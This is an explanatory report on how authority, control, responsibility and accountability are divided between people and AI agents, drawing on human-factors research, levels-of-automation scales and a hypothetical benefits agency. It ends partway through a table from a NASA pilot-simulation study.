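# Who decides when an AI agent acts: allocating authority between people and machines

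## What it means to have authority over a machine's action

Authority over a machine's action is the right to decide whether the machine may act, and within what limits. With simple machines, it is rarely unclear who has this authority, because the person who presses the button has decided. It can be less clear with AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools, such as sending a payment or editing a file. One person may have given an agent the right to pay a bill, a second may be able to stop the payment, and a third may have to explain it when the money reaches the wrong account.

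### Agents and the people around them

A tool here is software that an agent can use to act outside itself, such as a payment system, a database or an e-mail account. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text and code, including instructions for the tools. The software around the model, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a "harness", runs those instructions and returns the results. The agent repeatedly gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome, which affects what it does next. An ordinary payroll program, by contrast, follows steps that a programmer set in advance.

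The principal is the person or body on whose behalf, and within whose authority, the agent acts. "Agent" here means an AI system, though lawyers and economists use the word for anyone who acts for a principal. The deployer is the organisation that sets up the agent, gives it tools and credentials, and puts it to use. The principal and deployer are often the same body, but if a shop hires a software firm to run its customer service agent, the shop is the principal and the firm is the deployer.

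Two further roles belong to individual people. A reviewer must approve or refuse an action before it happens. A supervisor watches a machine at work and can step in. The same employee may do both jobs on the same day, but as a reviewer she responds to a request, while as a supervisor she has to notice for herself that something is wrong.

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from an industry group that works on digital identity, Bucci and Lu trace the principal's authority to roles, contracts and law. On their account, an automated system creates no authority of its own and can only exercise authority that a principal holds and has passed on. They also distinguish a system that recommends a payment, which influences the decision, from one that sends the payment, which exercises authority. This distinction is less clear in an office where staff accept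 nearly every recommendation, and Bucci and Lu do acknowledge that systems can shape the result by filtering, ranking or routing cases without formally deciding anything.

### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical national benefits agency runs an agent on its claims files. The agent can correct records, pay claimants and demand repayment. A caseworker may approve amounts up to 1,000 euros, a regional manager up to 10,000, and head office anything above that. The agency is both principal and deployer. Statute gives it the right to pay out and reclaim public money, and it delegates parts of that right to its staff.

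Suppose the agent compares a claimant's file with her tax record and finds that the agency has underpaid her by 640 euros. It prepares the payment, and a caseworker approves it. If the shortfall were 4,200 euros, the request would go to the regional manager, and at 18,000 euros it would go to head office. The payment software would accept any of these amounts, and only the agency's rules require a different approver for each. Corrections to records are harder to sort this way, because a new date of birth or household size has no euro amount but can change every later payment.

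### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has terms for describing authority over a machine's action. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) extends a framework that Flemisch's group published in 2012. The framework has four terms: ability, authority, control and responsibility.

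Ability means having the skill, information, time and resources to do something. People often overlook the need for time. A regional manager who knows the benefit rules by heart but has 300 requests to clear before noon lacks the ability to review them.

Authority means having permission to decide or do something, whether or not one is able to. An online shop's agent may be able to issue refunds because it holds working credentials for the payment system, but it lacks the authority if the shop reserves refunds for its staff. Conversely, a new caseworker may have the authority to approve 1,000 euros before she knows how to judge a claim. Among people, as Bucci and Lu point out, rules and professional norms keep ability and authority separate, since most employees understand that access to the till doesn't give them permission to take the money. With software, the deployer has to build in the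 difference through access controls and checks on each action, because without them a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

Control means actually influencing what happens. Flemisch and colleagues add that the influence must be strong enough for the situation to develop the way the controlling party prefers. A caseworker whose comments change one payment in fifty has some influence over the agent's work, but it would be odd to say that she controls it. Someone can also have the ability and authority to control an agent without exercising control, as when a supervisor who can stop the agent, and is allowed to, does nothing while it pays the wrong person.

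The usual example of authority without control is an aircraft cockpit. While the co-pilot flies, the co-pilot controls the aircraft, but the captain keeps the authority and can take over at any time, even if the co-pilot is better at that particular landing. This arrangement involves two kinds of permission. Control authority is permission to carry out a given share of a task, and change authority is permission to change who holds that share.

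Responsibility is a duty that someone is given beforehand and can be judged on afterwards. The party responsible for an action may not be the one that controls it. The benefits agent transfers the 640 euros, for example, but the caseworker had the duty to check the account number first. People's sense of responsibility can also differ from their assigned duties, so a caseworker may lose sleep over an error that the rules never required her to prevent.

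The framework also contains a rule about how the terms should fit together. Taking one person and one set of tasks, it comes to this:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody can put numbers on these quantities in advance, so the signs are best read as a comparison of tasks. The caseworker should be responsible only for tasks she has permission to decide, and she should have permission to decide only tasks she can do. If the agency blames her for a 4,200-euro payment, it breaks the first half of the rule. The regional manager with 300 requests before noon breaks the second half, through no fault of his own. This is a principle for designers, based on fairness and good sense rather than experiment, and organisations routinely ignore it.

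### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper from the study of government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

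This definition is deliberately narrow. If the benefits agency put its payment logs on a public website, it would be transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable unless a particular body could question it about the logs and the agency could face consequences. Those consequences may be informal. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, cannot impose sanctions but are still good at getting redress. A forum may also watch the actor at work, but the actor gives its account mainly after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also says.

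People confuse accountability with responsibility partly because French, German and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent for the English word "accountability". At the benefits agency, a caseworker has a duty to check bank details before she approves a payment. If nobody ever asks how she did it, she is responsible without being accountable. The head of the agency is accountable for the payment because he may have to explain it to parliament, even though he never saw it.

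The forum also doesn't have to be the principal. Parliament delegates power to a minister and then questions the minister about its use, but a court can demand an account from an official even though it delegated no power to them. A claimant who receives a mistaken repayment demand can take the agency to court, where the agency will have to answer for the mistake whatever its internal approval limits were.

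The agent itself cannot be the accountable actor under Bovens's definition, in which the actors are people and organisations. The consequences he lists (fines, disciplinary measures, a ruined career) cannot affect a piece of software. An agent can produce a written justification on request, and that may be useful evidence, but the account has to come from somebody who set the agent up, authorised it or approved what it did.

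### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role while a machine acts. With a human in the loop, the agent stops before each action and waits for a reviewer to approve it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a supervisor watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches the action as it happens, though somebody may have set limits beforehand and may check the results later. People debating autonomous weapons use the same three phrases. Machine learning engineers also use "human in the loop" in a different sense, for people who label data or correct a model during its training rather than approve its actions.

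The shorthand fits single actions better than whole systems. The benefits agent, for example, might send acknowledgement letters with nobody watching, correct misspelt street names while a supervisor looks on, and wait for approval before every payment. Levels of automation draw finer distinctions by ranking how much a machine does without a new human decision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves the top of its scale for systems that perform all tasks without oversight or control and, citing a 2025 publication, states that none is yet in operation. Even if that is still right, agents could be taking many individual actions that no person approved.

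How much an agent can do and how closely people control it are separate choices. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that can take powerful and often irreversible actions but act only on human direction, and recommends that arrangement where the law is strict. An agent that can spend an entire benefits budget may still need human approval for every payment, while a harmless one that sorts the post can run unattended.

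*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the standard argument that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, supported by monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Approval requirements can then loosen as an agent proves reliable. The obstacle to approving everything is partly cost. The benefits agency could approve every step if it hired enough reviewers, but then the agent would save it very little.

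One weakness of being on the loop is that the supervisor needs time to intervene. The right to switch off a program gives little control to somebody who needs minutes to understand what it did in seconds. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped to set off a sudden stock market collapse, the "flash crash". Flemisch and colleagues use it as an example of insufficient control, because the programs traded too fast and on too large a scale for people to manage.

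### From Fitts's lists to agents

The question of how to divide work between people and machines took its modern form in American air traffic control. Fitts (1951) edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report in which ten psychologists asked, "What should men do and what should machines do?" They answered partly with two lists, one of what people do better and one of what machines do better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. A designer who followed the lists literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. The psychologists were more careful than many of their readers, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build later. Several entries on the human list, such as recognising patterns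 and storing large amounts of information, are now out of date.

| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
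| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Every entry on Fitts's lists concerns ability, and ability does not confer authority. An agent that calculates overpayments more accurately than any caseworker does not therefore have the right to demand repayment. De Winter and Dodou defend the lists as a fair description of why people automate, but critics they cite object that giving a task to a machine also changes what the remaining people are good and bad at. By the 1970s, engineers such as Thomas Sheridan were describing supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, a computer does the work through its own sensors and motors, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. This gave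 people the job of monitoring machines, which Fitts's report had judged them extremely poor at, although its foreword treated that judgement as open to dispute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects this research to present-day agents and argues that current ways of overseeing them erode the overseer's ability to do it. Fitts and Sheridan could also start from a known set of functions and divide them between people and machines. An agent built on a language model chooses its approach while it works, so, as Bucci and Lu note, the people writing the rules may be unable to foresee which permissions it will need. Halfway through a claim, for example, the benefits agent may turn to an employer's payroll records that nobody at the agency had thought to put on either list.

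## Levels of automation: how much a machine may do without asking

Fitts's lists assigned each function either to people or to machines, but people and machines often share a function. A machine may propose a payment and leave the decision to a person, or it may make the payment unless a person stops it. Levels of automation rank such arrangements by how much the machine may do without asking.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

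The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and ranked the ways in which an operator and a computer could share the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later shortened the wording, and it is their version that most people know. In paraphrase:

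| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person objects | May veto |
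| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May or may not find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

In the slightly different 1978 wording of level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and then whether to tell anyone.

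The right to decide moves from person to machine between levels 5 and 6. Suppose the benefits agent finds that a claimant is owed 640 euros. At level 5 it prepares the payment and waits for the caseworker to approve it. At level 6 it sends the payment after, say, two hours unless she objects. She can prevent the payment at either level, but if she is on holiday, the claimant gets paid only at level 6, where the agent treats her silence as approval. At level 7 she can no longer stop the payment.

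Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person finds out. This has little effect on who decided, but it matters a great deal for accountability, because the head of the agency can hardly explain a payment to parliament if nobody told him about it.

The machine gains influence over a decision before it gains the authority to make it. At level 3 the caseworker still makes the choice, but if the agent has left the right answer off its shortlist, she may never consider it. The scale also leaves out who set the goal and who may move the agent from one level to another. Perhaps it was never meant to be relied on so heavily. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

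### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mostly describe how a decision is made, but a machine can also help before and after it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a hospital might let software make a diagnosis on its own but have a doctor choose the treatment.

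The benefits agency could set up its agent like this, using the ten levels loosely for all four stages:

| Stage | Underpayment of 640 euros | Overpayment of 640 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Agent fetches the claim file and tax record, and lists what it fetched if asked (level 8) | The same (level 8) |
| Analysing it | Agent calculates the shortfall and always shows the result (level 7) | Agent calculates the excess and always shows the result (level 7) |
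| Choosing an action | Agent suggests paying the full amount (level 4) | Agent lists the options: demand it all, agree instalments or waive the debt (level 2) |
| Acting | Agent sends the money once the caseworker approves (level 5) | Caseworker writes and sends the letter herself (level 1) |

The agent does the same calculation in both cases, but the agency gives it less authority over the overpayment because a mistaken demand for repayment could leave a poor family without rent money, while a mistaken payment mostly costs the agency money.

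*Designing automation for human use* gives criteria for choosing levels in the model. Designers should first consider four effects on people: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. They should then consider the machine's reliability, the risks of a wrong decision and how easily the system fits together. The effects on people come first because automation changes the job of whoever remains, so a designer who considers only the machine will miss some of the drawbacks.

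### A level as a bundle of tasks and resources

Four stages are still a coarse way to describe an agent with dozens of tools. Miller and Parasuraman treated a level of automation as a description of what one party has delegated to another. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of an assistant who books travel. The assistant has more autonomy if the boss can say "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" instead of specifying the website, flight and hotel, if nobody needs to approve each booking, or if the spending limit is 5,000 dollars rather than 100.

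The breadth of the task and the resources the machine may use are separate dimensions, and the person delegating must decide how much authority goes with each. Miller defines a level of automation as the combination of certain tasks, with some authority to decide how to do them, and certain resources, with some authority to decide how to use them. Delegating a broad task also delegates the smaller tasks within it, though the person can still constrain any of them.

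Specifying authority over resources separately lets us determine whether the benefits agent oversteps when it consults an employer's payroll records halfway through a claim, which the ten levels leave open. On Miller's account, it does if the agency delegated the calculation along with the claim files and tax records but nothing else. The agency might also let the agent settle underpayments by itself but give it only 20,000 euros a week for them.

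Miller replaces the ten levels with seven categories of authority. With *full* authority, the machine decides and acts without reporting back. With *inform*, it must report, but the person can't override it. With *override*, it goes ahead unless the person steps in, and with *approval*, it submits a plan and waits. With *recommend*, the person chooses the plan and who will carry it out. With *monitor*, the person plans and acts while the machine offers criticism. With *none*, the person has delegated nothing.

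Monitoring is a sensible way to use an agent, but it has no obvious place among the ten levels. For example, a caseworker could decide a claim herself and have the agent alert her if she has used last year's rates. With override, as with any on-the-loop arrangement, the person may be too slow to step in, and Miller adds that stepping in could itself destabilise the system.

The categories can vary within a single job. In Miller's example, an operator sends a drone to photograph a target. The drone's software needs approval to take off, has full authority over the route, and can only recommend how to take the photograph. Somebody has to write down all these permissions. A national agency with hundreds of tasks and many kinds of record would need a long list, and a busy manager may well prefer a single number.

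### Performance as automation rises

The choice of level matters for safety if people perform differently at different levels, and researchers have tested this since around 1990. The main summary of their work is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It combines 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as air traffic control, process control and flying drones. A system counted as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage or covered later stages, so a machine that chooses an action ranked above one that only analyses information. Jamieson and Skraaning later examined the meta-analysis closely in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

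Few of the original studies reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation and ranked the results, treating two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of +1 for performance means that people did better with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they did worse with every step. They averaged the values across experiments:

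| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Side task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Side task, after the automation broke down | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked and hurt them when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The evidence is strongest for performance on the main task. The results for workload and situation awareness only just reached, or just missed, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and individual experiments gave conflicting results. Two of the twelve workload studies found that people felt much busier with more automation.

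The effect was much larger in the six experiments comparing machines that only gathered or analysed information with machines that also chose an action. In those experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so someone who has stopped choosing is less ready to take over. Onnasch and colleagues therefore doubt the common advice that a medium level of automation is best. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it would be dangerous for them to have to take over unexpectedly.

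That −0.90 needs some caution, because most of the six experiments did not test a breakdown, and the figure seems to rest on two that did, both from the Berlin laboratory where Onnasch worked. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, describes one of them, which tested three aids with different degrees of automation for a supervisory control task. People did better and felt less busy with an aid than without one, but those who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual work.

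Other experiments fit the pattern less well. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people had lower workload and higher situation awareness when the machine selected among the options, although performance barely improved. The arrangement in which person and machine drew up the options together did worst. If that holds elsewhere, designers can't assume that shared work is a safe compromise between manual and automatic control.

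At the benefits agency, the finding about breakdowns would matter when the agent goes offline and caseworkers have to calculate entitlements by hand. It is less relevant when the agent keeps running and makes a plausible mistake, because the breakdown measure covered complete failures, in which people knew or soon learned that they had to take over. A language model that misreads a tax record will usually produce a payment request that looks like all the others.

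### The dispute over levels

The evidence looks weaker for skilled workers than for students, who were the subjects in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four and added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, routine performance was better in a study of airline pilots, worse in a study of military personnel working outside their own specialism, and no different in the other three. The nuclear operators had better situation awareness with more automation, whereas the lumberjack prediction is that it would be worse.

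From this evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the levels are poor predictors of how experts will perform in complex workplaces. They are right that the meta-analysis should have carried a warning about this. But only one of the five studies measured what happened when people had to take back the main task. That study, of air traffic controllers, found no relation. So the most worrying prediction has barely been tested among experts, and five small studies with different tasks are not enough to refute it.

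Their other evidence comes from industry. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of automation for the cockpit, then dropped them after some experience. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off independently, and the combinations don't fall on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody had. Like the cockpit systems, a benefits agent's separate permissions for letters, records and payments can be combined in ways that don't fall on a single scale.

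David Kaber, who had run many of the experiments on levels, defended them in the opening paper of a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue was about research methods that lag behind the rapid automation of cars, trucks and drones. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber accepted that individual experiments conflict, that research should move from artificial tasks to real ones, and that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. But he considered the levels useful to designers, wanted finer-grained versions, and saw no reason to discard them before there was a replacement. He also pointed out that the engineering body SAE had adopted levels for self-driving cars.

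Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly isn't useful, and that the lack of an alternative is a poor reason to keep a faulty concept after 65 years. They add that the SAE levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, two of the most common ways a car takes over from its driver. Wickens (2017), who helped write both the four-stage model and the meta-analysis, takes a middle position in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns.

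Another objection is that levels describe what the machine does and leave out the work that people and machines do together. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues argue that designers should start from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, who reviewed methods for dividing up work, add that each party's functions have to make sense as a set, and that the division shouldn't create more coordination than people can manage. Two benefits agents can both work at level 5 yet give the caseworker very different jobs. One displays the records behind its 640 euros and lets the caseworker correct a figure and recalculate. The other displays only the total and a button marked "approve".

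Shneiderman objects to a single scale from human control to automation because it implies that more of one means less of the other. He proposes two separate axes, so that a system can have high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but lets the surgeon make more precise cuts than an unaided hand could. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and low automation, and a mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman also rejects the view of computers as teammates or partners.

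His argument works better for whole systems than for single decisions. The benefits agency could automate far more of its calculations and also give caseworkers better ways to inspect, correct and undo them, which would increase both automation and human control. But when the 640 euros leaves the account, the agent either needed someone's approval or didn't. A scale of permission can record which, even if it doesn't predict how well the caseworker will perform. Most of the dispute is about prediction, so the levels may still be useful for recording authority even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about everything else.

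### Scales for AI agents

Several groups published new scales for AI agents in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree about what a scale should measure. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) summarise the five roles in *Separating Capability from Permission*. An operator manages the planning or approves actions beforehand. A collaborator passes control back and forth with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent plans and does most of the work. An approver steps in only where the consequences are serious, and an observer only watches, with an emergency stop available.

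Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at an ExxonMobil technology company, like the clarity of these roles but object that they give an organisation no way to assess what an agent can do or to decide which role is safe. Their own framework has two scales. Capability levels, C1 to C5, run from a model that recognises patterns to an agent that could run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy levels, A1 to A5, record what the organisation permits:

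- At A1, people do the work and call on the agent for small, bounded tasks.
- At A2, the agent advises and people act.
- At A3, the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard.
- At A4, people set goals and limits in advance and don't approve individual steps, even though some may be irreversible.
- At A5, people set policy and the agent makes the decisions within it.

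An agent's capability limits its level of permission, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, consider a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the project needs a redesign. The company has applied this to a working data engineering agent, which it rated as highly capable but deliberately kept at a lower level of permission. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. They also warn that reversibility depends on the setting, because a coding agent's changes to stored source code are easy to undo but its commands to a chemical plant aren't.

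This separates ability from authority, which the ten levels and many later scales combine. Oddly, though, moving up from A1 to A2 can reduce what an agent is allowed to do, because an agent at A1 may carry out a small task when someone calls it, while an agent at A2 may only advise.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems by the strongest thing they do without a new human decision. These systems keep online services running, for instance by finding out why a shop's checkout page has slowed down. L0 systems score or classify data they are given. L1 systems, or copilots, explain and recommend. L2 systems investigate by choosing their own queries, but can't change anything. L3 systems prepare an action, or carry it out once a person has explicitly approved it. L4 systems carry out reversible actions of a kind that people have approved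 in advance.

These levels rest on a formal rule. At any moment, there is a set of actions that the agent may take without a new human decision, and every other action requires one. Gathering more evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it can't enlarge the set. An agent that is 99 per cent certain which server to restart still has to ask if restarting servers isn't in the set.

Zhao and colleagues then classified 22 systems built on language models by what they had done in published evaluations rather than what their designers intended. Fourteen were copilots and six were read-only investigators. Only two could change anything, and both worked within narrow limits. One was tested in a user study and the other in interactive test environments, so neither had been shown in a controlled comparison to improve a live service. The audit covers one technical field, and companies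 may run more autonomous systems without publishing anything about them, but it shows how far the published evidence lags behind talk of autonomous operation.

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) bases its scale on four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks, and to change who works on what. An agent at AL0 has none of these, and at AL1 it can only make suggestions. At AL2 it may carry out assigned tasks, at AL3 it may also break them up and start subtasks, and at AL4 it may rearrange the team. The level depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same agent could be at AL3 on a prototype and AL1 on software for a hospital. The proposal is conceptual and untested, though the paper illustrates it with one tool for analysing software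 requirements.

Applying each scale to the same benefits agent makes the differences clearer. In the first arrangement below, the agent makes routine corrections on its own but pays a claimant only after a caseworker approves. In the second, it pays without approval and reports afterwards.

| Scale | What determines the level | Pays after approval | Pays, then reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and what the person learns | 5 | 7 |
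| Miller | Authority over each task and resource | Approval | Inform |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | Approver (fourth of five) | Observer (fifth of five) |
| Zheng and colleagues | What the organisation permits | A3 | A4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Strongest action without a new human decision | L3 | L4, if the payment is reversible |
| Hasan and colleagues | Authority to act, divide, start and reorganise work | AL2 or AL3 | AL2 or AL3 |

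A company's claim that its agent runs at "level 4" therefore means little unless the company names the scale. The scale of Hasan and colleagues may not separate an agent that waits for approval from one that acts unless someone objects, because its levels depend more on whether the agent starts the work itself than on whether it asks before paying. They match AL2 to levels 5 and 6 of the original ten, which puts both kinds of agent in the same class.

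Zhao and colleagues have the most useful criterion for questions of authority, because an auditor can check whether a person made a new decision before the money moved. Their definition of L3 blurs this criterion slightly, since an agent that acts only after explicit approval isn't acting without a new human decision. Their L4 also has a gap. It covers reversible actions, but a payment to a claimant who has already spent the money on rent is reversible in principle but not in practice. An agency that let its agent make such payments alone would be giving it an authority that this scale doesn't describe.

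## Responsibility without authority: when the person blamed did not decide

An auditor can learn from an agent's level of automation whether it needed approval for a payment, but not who is responsible if the payment was wrong. Organisations often assign that responsibility to whoever works closest to the machine, who sometimes had little say in what it did.

### Why responsibility should stay within authority and ability

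Flemisch and colleagues' rule is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. The first limit matters because a caseworker who isn't allowed to stop a repayment demand can prevent a mistaken one only by breaking the agency's rules, and it would be unfair to blame her for obeying them. The second matters because if the agency lets her decide cases she lacks the skill or time to judge, she will decide some of them badly, and her colleagues will rely on those decisions anyway. Together, the two limits imply that nobody should have to answer for more than they are able to do.

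People who think highly of their own ability tend to want authority to match. Someone who has both the ability and the authority to prevent harm may also acquire a responsibility that nobody assigned, like a bystander who could have helped a person in danger but walked on. A supervisor who notices the agent paying a dead claimant and has a stop button can hardly excuse herself by saying that payments weren't part of her job.

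The law sometimes makes designers break the rule that a person's authority should not exceed their ability. Flemisch and colleagues describe prototype cars that could take over in an emergency too sudden for the driver to handle. Liability law required that the driver still be able to override the car.

### The double bind

Flemisch and colleagues added ability to the link between responsibility and authority, which they credit to Woods and Cook's *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* (2002), among others. The problem was already familiar in 1985, when Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, imagined a computer consultant like those artificial intelligence researchers were then building. The user starts a session, the machine requests the data it needs and produces a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The designers have put their effort into the machine's expertise and left the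 user to fetch data and filter out bad answers.

The user is formally able to overrule the machine, but in practice she can only accept or reject its answer, because she took no part in working it out. Woods expected people in this position to respond in one of two ways. Some would always reject the machine's answer, perhaps by finding reasons to call it unreliable. Others would never override it, because the consequences for them of a wrong override would be too serious. They would still be responsible for decisions they had left to the machine. Woods called this a double bind and contrasted it with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

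Hindsight makes the user's position worse. She is judged wrong if she rejects advice that turns out to be good or follows advice that turns out to be bad. She is also judged wrong if she rightly distrusts the advice but then fails to solve the problem herself.

Written rules alone can trap people in the same way. Hirschhorn (1993) studied an American nuclear plant whose managers, after the Three Mile Island accident, demanded word-for-word compliance with every procedure. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Technicians were at fault whether they broke a bad procedure that nobody had yet corrected or followed it and the job went wrong. They coped by secretly working around the rules, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

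Woods's remedy was to build machines that help people reach a decision and to treat the machine's output as evidence. A caseworker would then see which tax record produced the 640 euros and could test the figure against what she knows of the claimant. However, reviewers of an agent's work usually lack the time to do this.

### Four hundred proposals a day

Suppose the benefits agent makes 400 payment proposals a day, and a proper check of each takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 40 hours a day. The agency gives the job to one caseworker, who has six hours a day for it. She can check 60 proposals, or 15 per cent, but is held responsible for all 400.

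She may approve or refuse any of the agent's proposals, so her responsibility doesn't exceed her authority, but each day brings 340 more proposals than she can check. If the agent waits for her approval, the unchecked pile will reach 1,700 by the end of a five-day week, while claimants go without rent money. If she approves the rest unread, she will answer for payments she has never looked at. Either choice can get her into trouble, however diligent she is.

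Suppose that 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong, which is eight a day. If she picks her 60 at random and catches every error in them, she will stop about one of the eight on an average day. She could do better by picking the riskiest cases, if the agency can tell which those are. But she probably won't catch every error in the cases she checks.

The agency has several ways to restore the rule. It could assign seven caseworkers, enough to cover 40 hours of checking a day at six hours each, or it could limit the agent to 60 proposals a day. Either would use up much of the saving that made the agent attractive. It could also shorten the check, but one caseworker covering all 400 proposals would have 54 seconds for each, and the agency would need to show that such a short check finds errors.

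The simplest way to match responsibility to authority is to change who answers for what. The caseworker answers for the 60 proposals she checked, and the manager who decided that the other 340 could go out unchecked answers for that decision. Managers may like this less, but it fits the facts better because the manager had the authority to hire more people or slow the agent down and did neither.

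### The cost of answering for someone else's work

The six minutes per proposal are an example of the extra work that arises when one party acts and another is responsible for the result. The responsible party has to find out what the other is doing, monitor it and perhaps step in. Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh and their colleagues, who study aviation, call this split a mismatch between authority and responsibility. They use "authority" to mean being assigned to carry out a task, which is narrower than having permission to decide. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) lists mismatches among eight problems that a division of work can cause. Designers can count the mismatched functions on paper, or simulate the work and count the monitoring tasks they create.

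A mismatch between authority and responsibility can be deliberate. Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility*, points out that having one party check another adds a layer of safety. But the checker has to monitor the other party continuously, because nobody knows beforehand when it will fail, and needs the same or equivalent information. A caseworker checking the 640 euros has to read the claim file and the tax record that the agent has already read.

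In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA, Johnson tested the idea with a simulated pilot flying a simulated airliner on its descent into Los Angeles. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work, with 90 flights for each. The flights varied in their conditions (a late descent, a change of route, an unexpected tailwind), how far ahead the pilot planned, and how many tasks he could handle at once. The averages below come from the 30 flights per arrangement in which the pilot had practically no limit on his tasks.

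| Arrangement | Who does what | Mismatched functions | Average pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Automation flies the programmed route and takes in air traffic instructions directly | 3 | 543 |
| Mostly automated | Automation flies the route, but the pilot receives the instructions and programs them | 2 | 544 |
| Mixed | Automation manages the lateral route, and the pilot sets the vertical targets | 1 | 902 |
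| Mostly manual | Pilot sets the targets for heading, speed and altitude, and the autopilot holds them | 0 | 773 |

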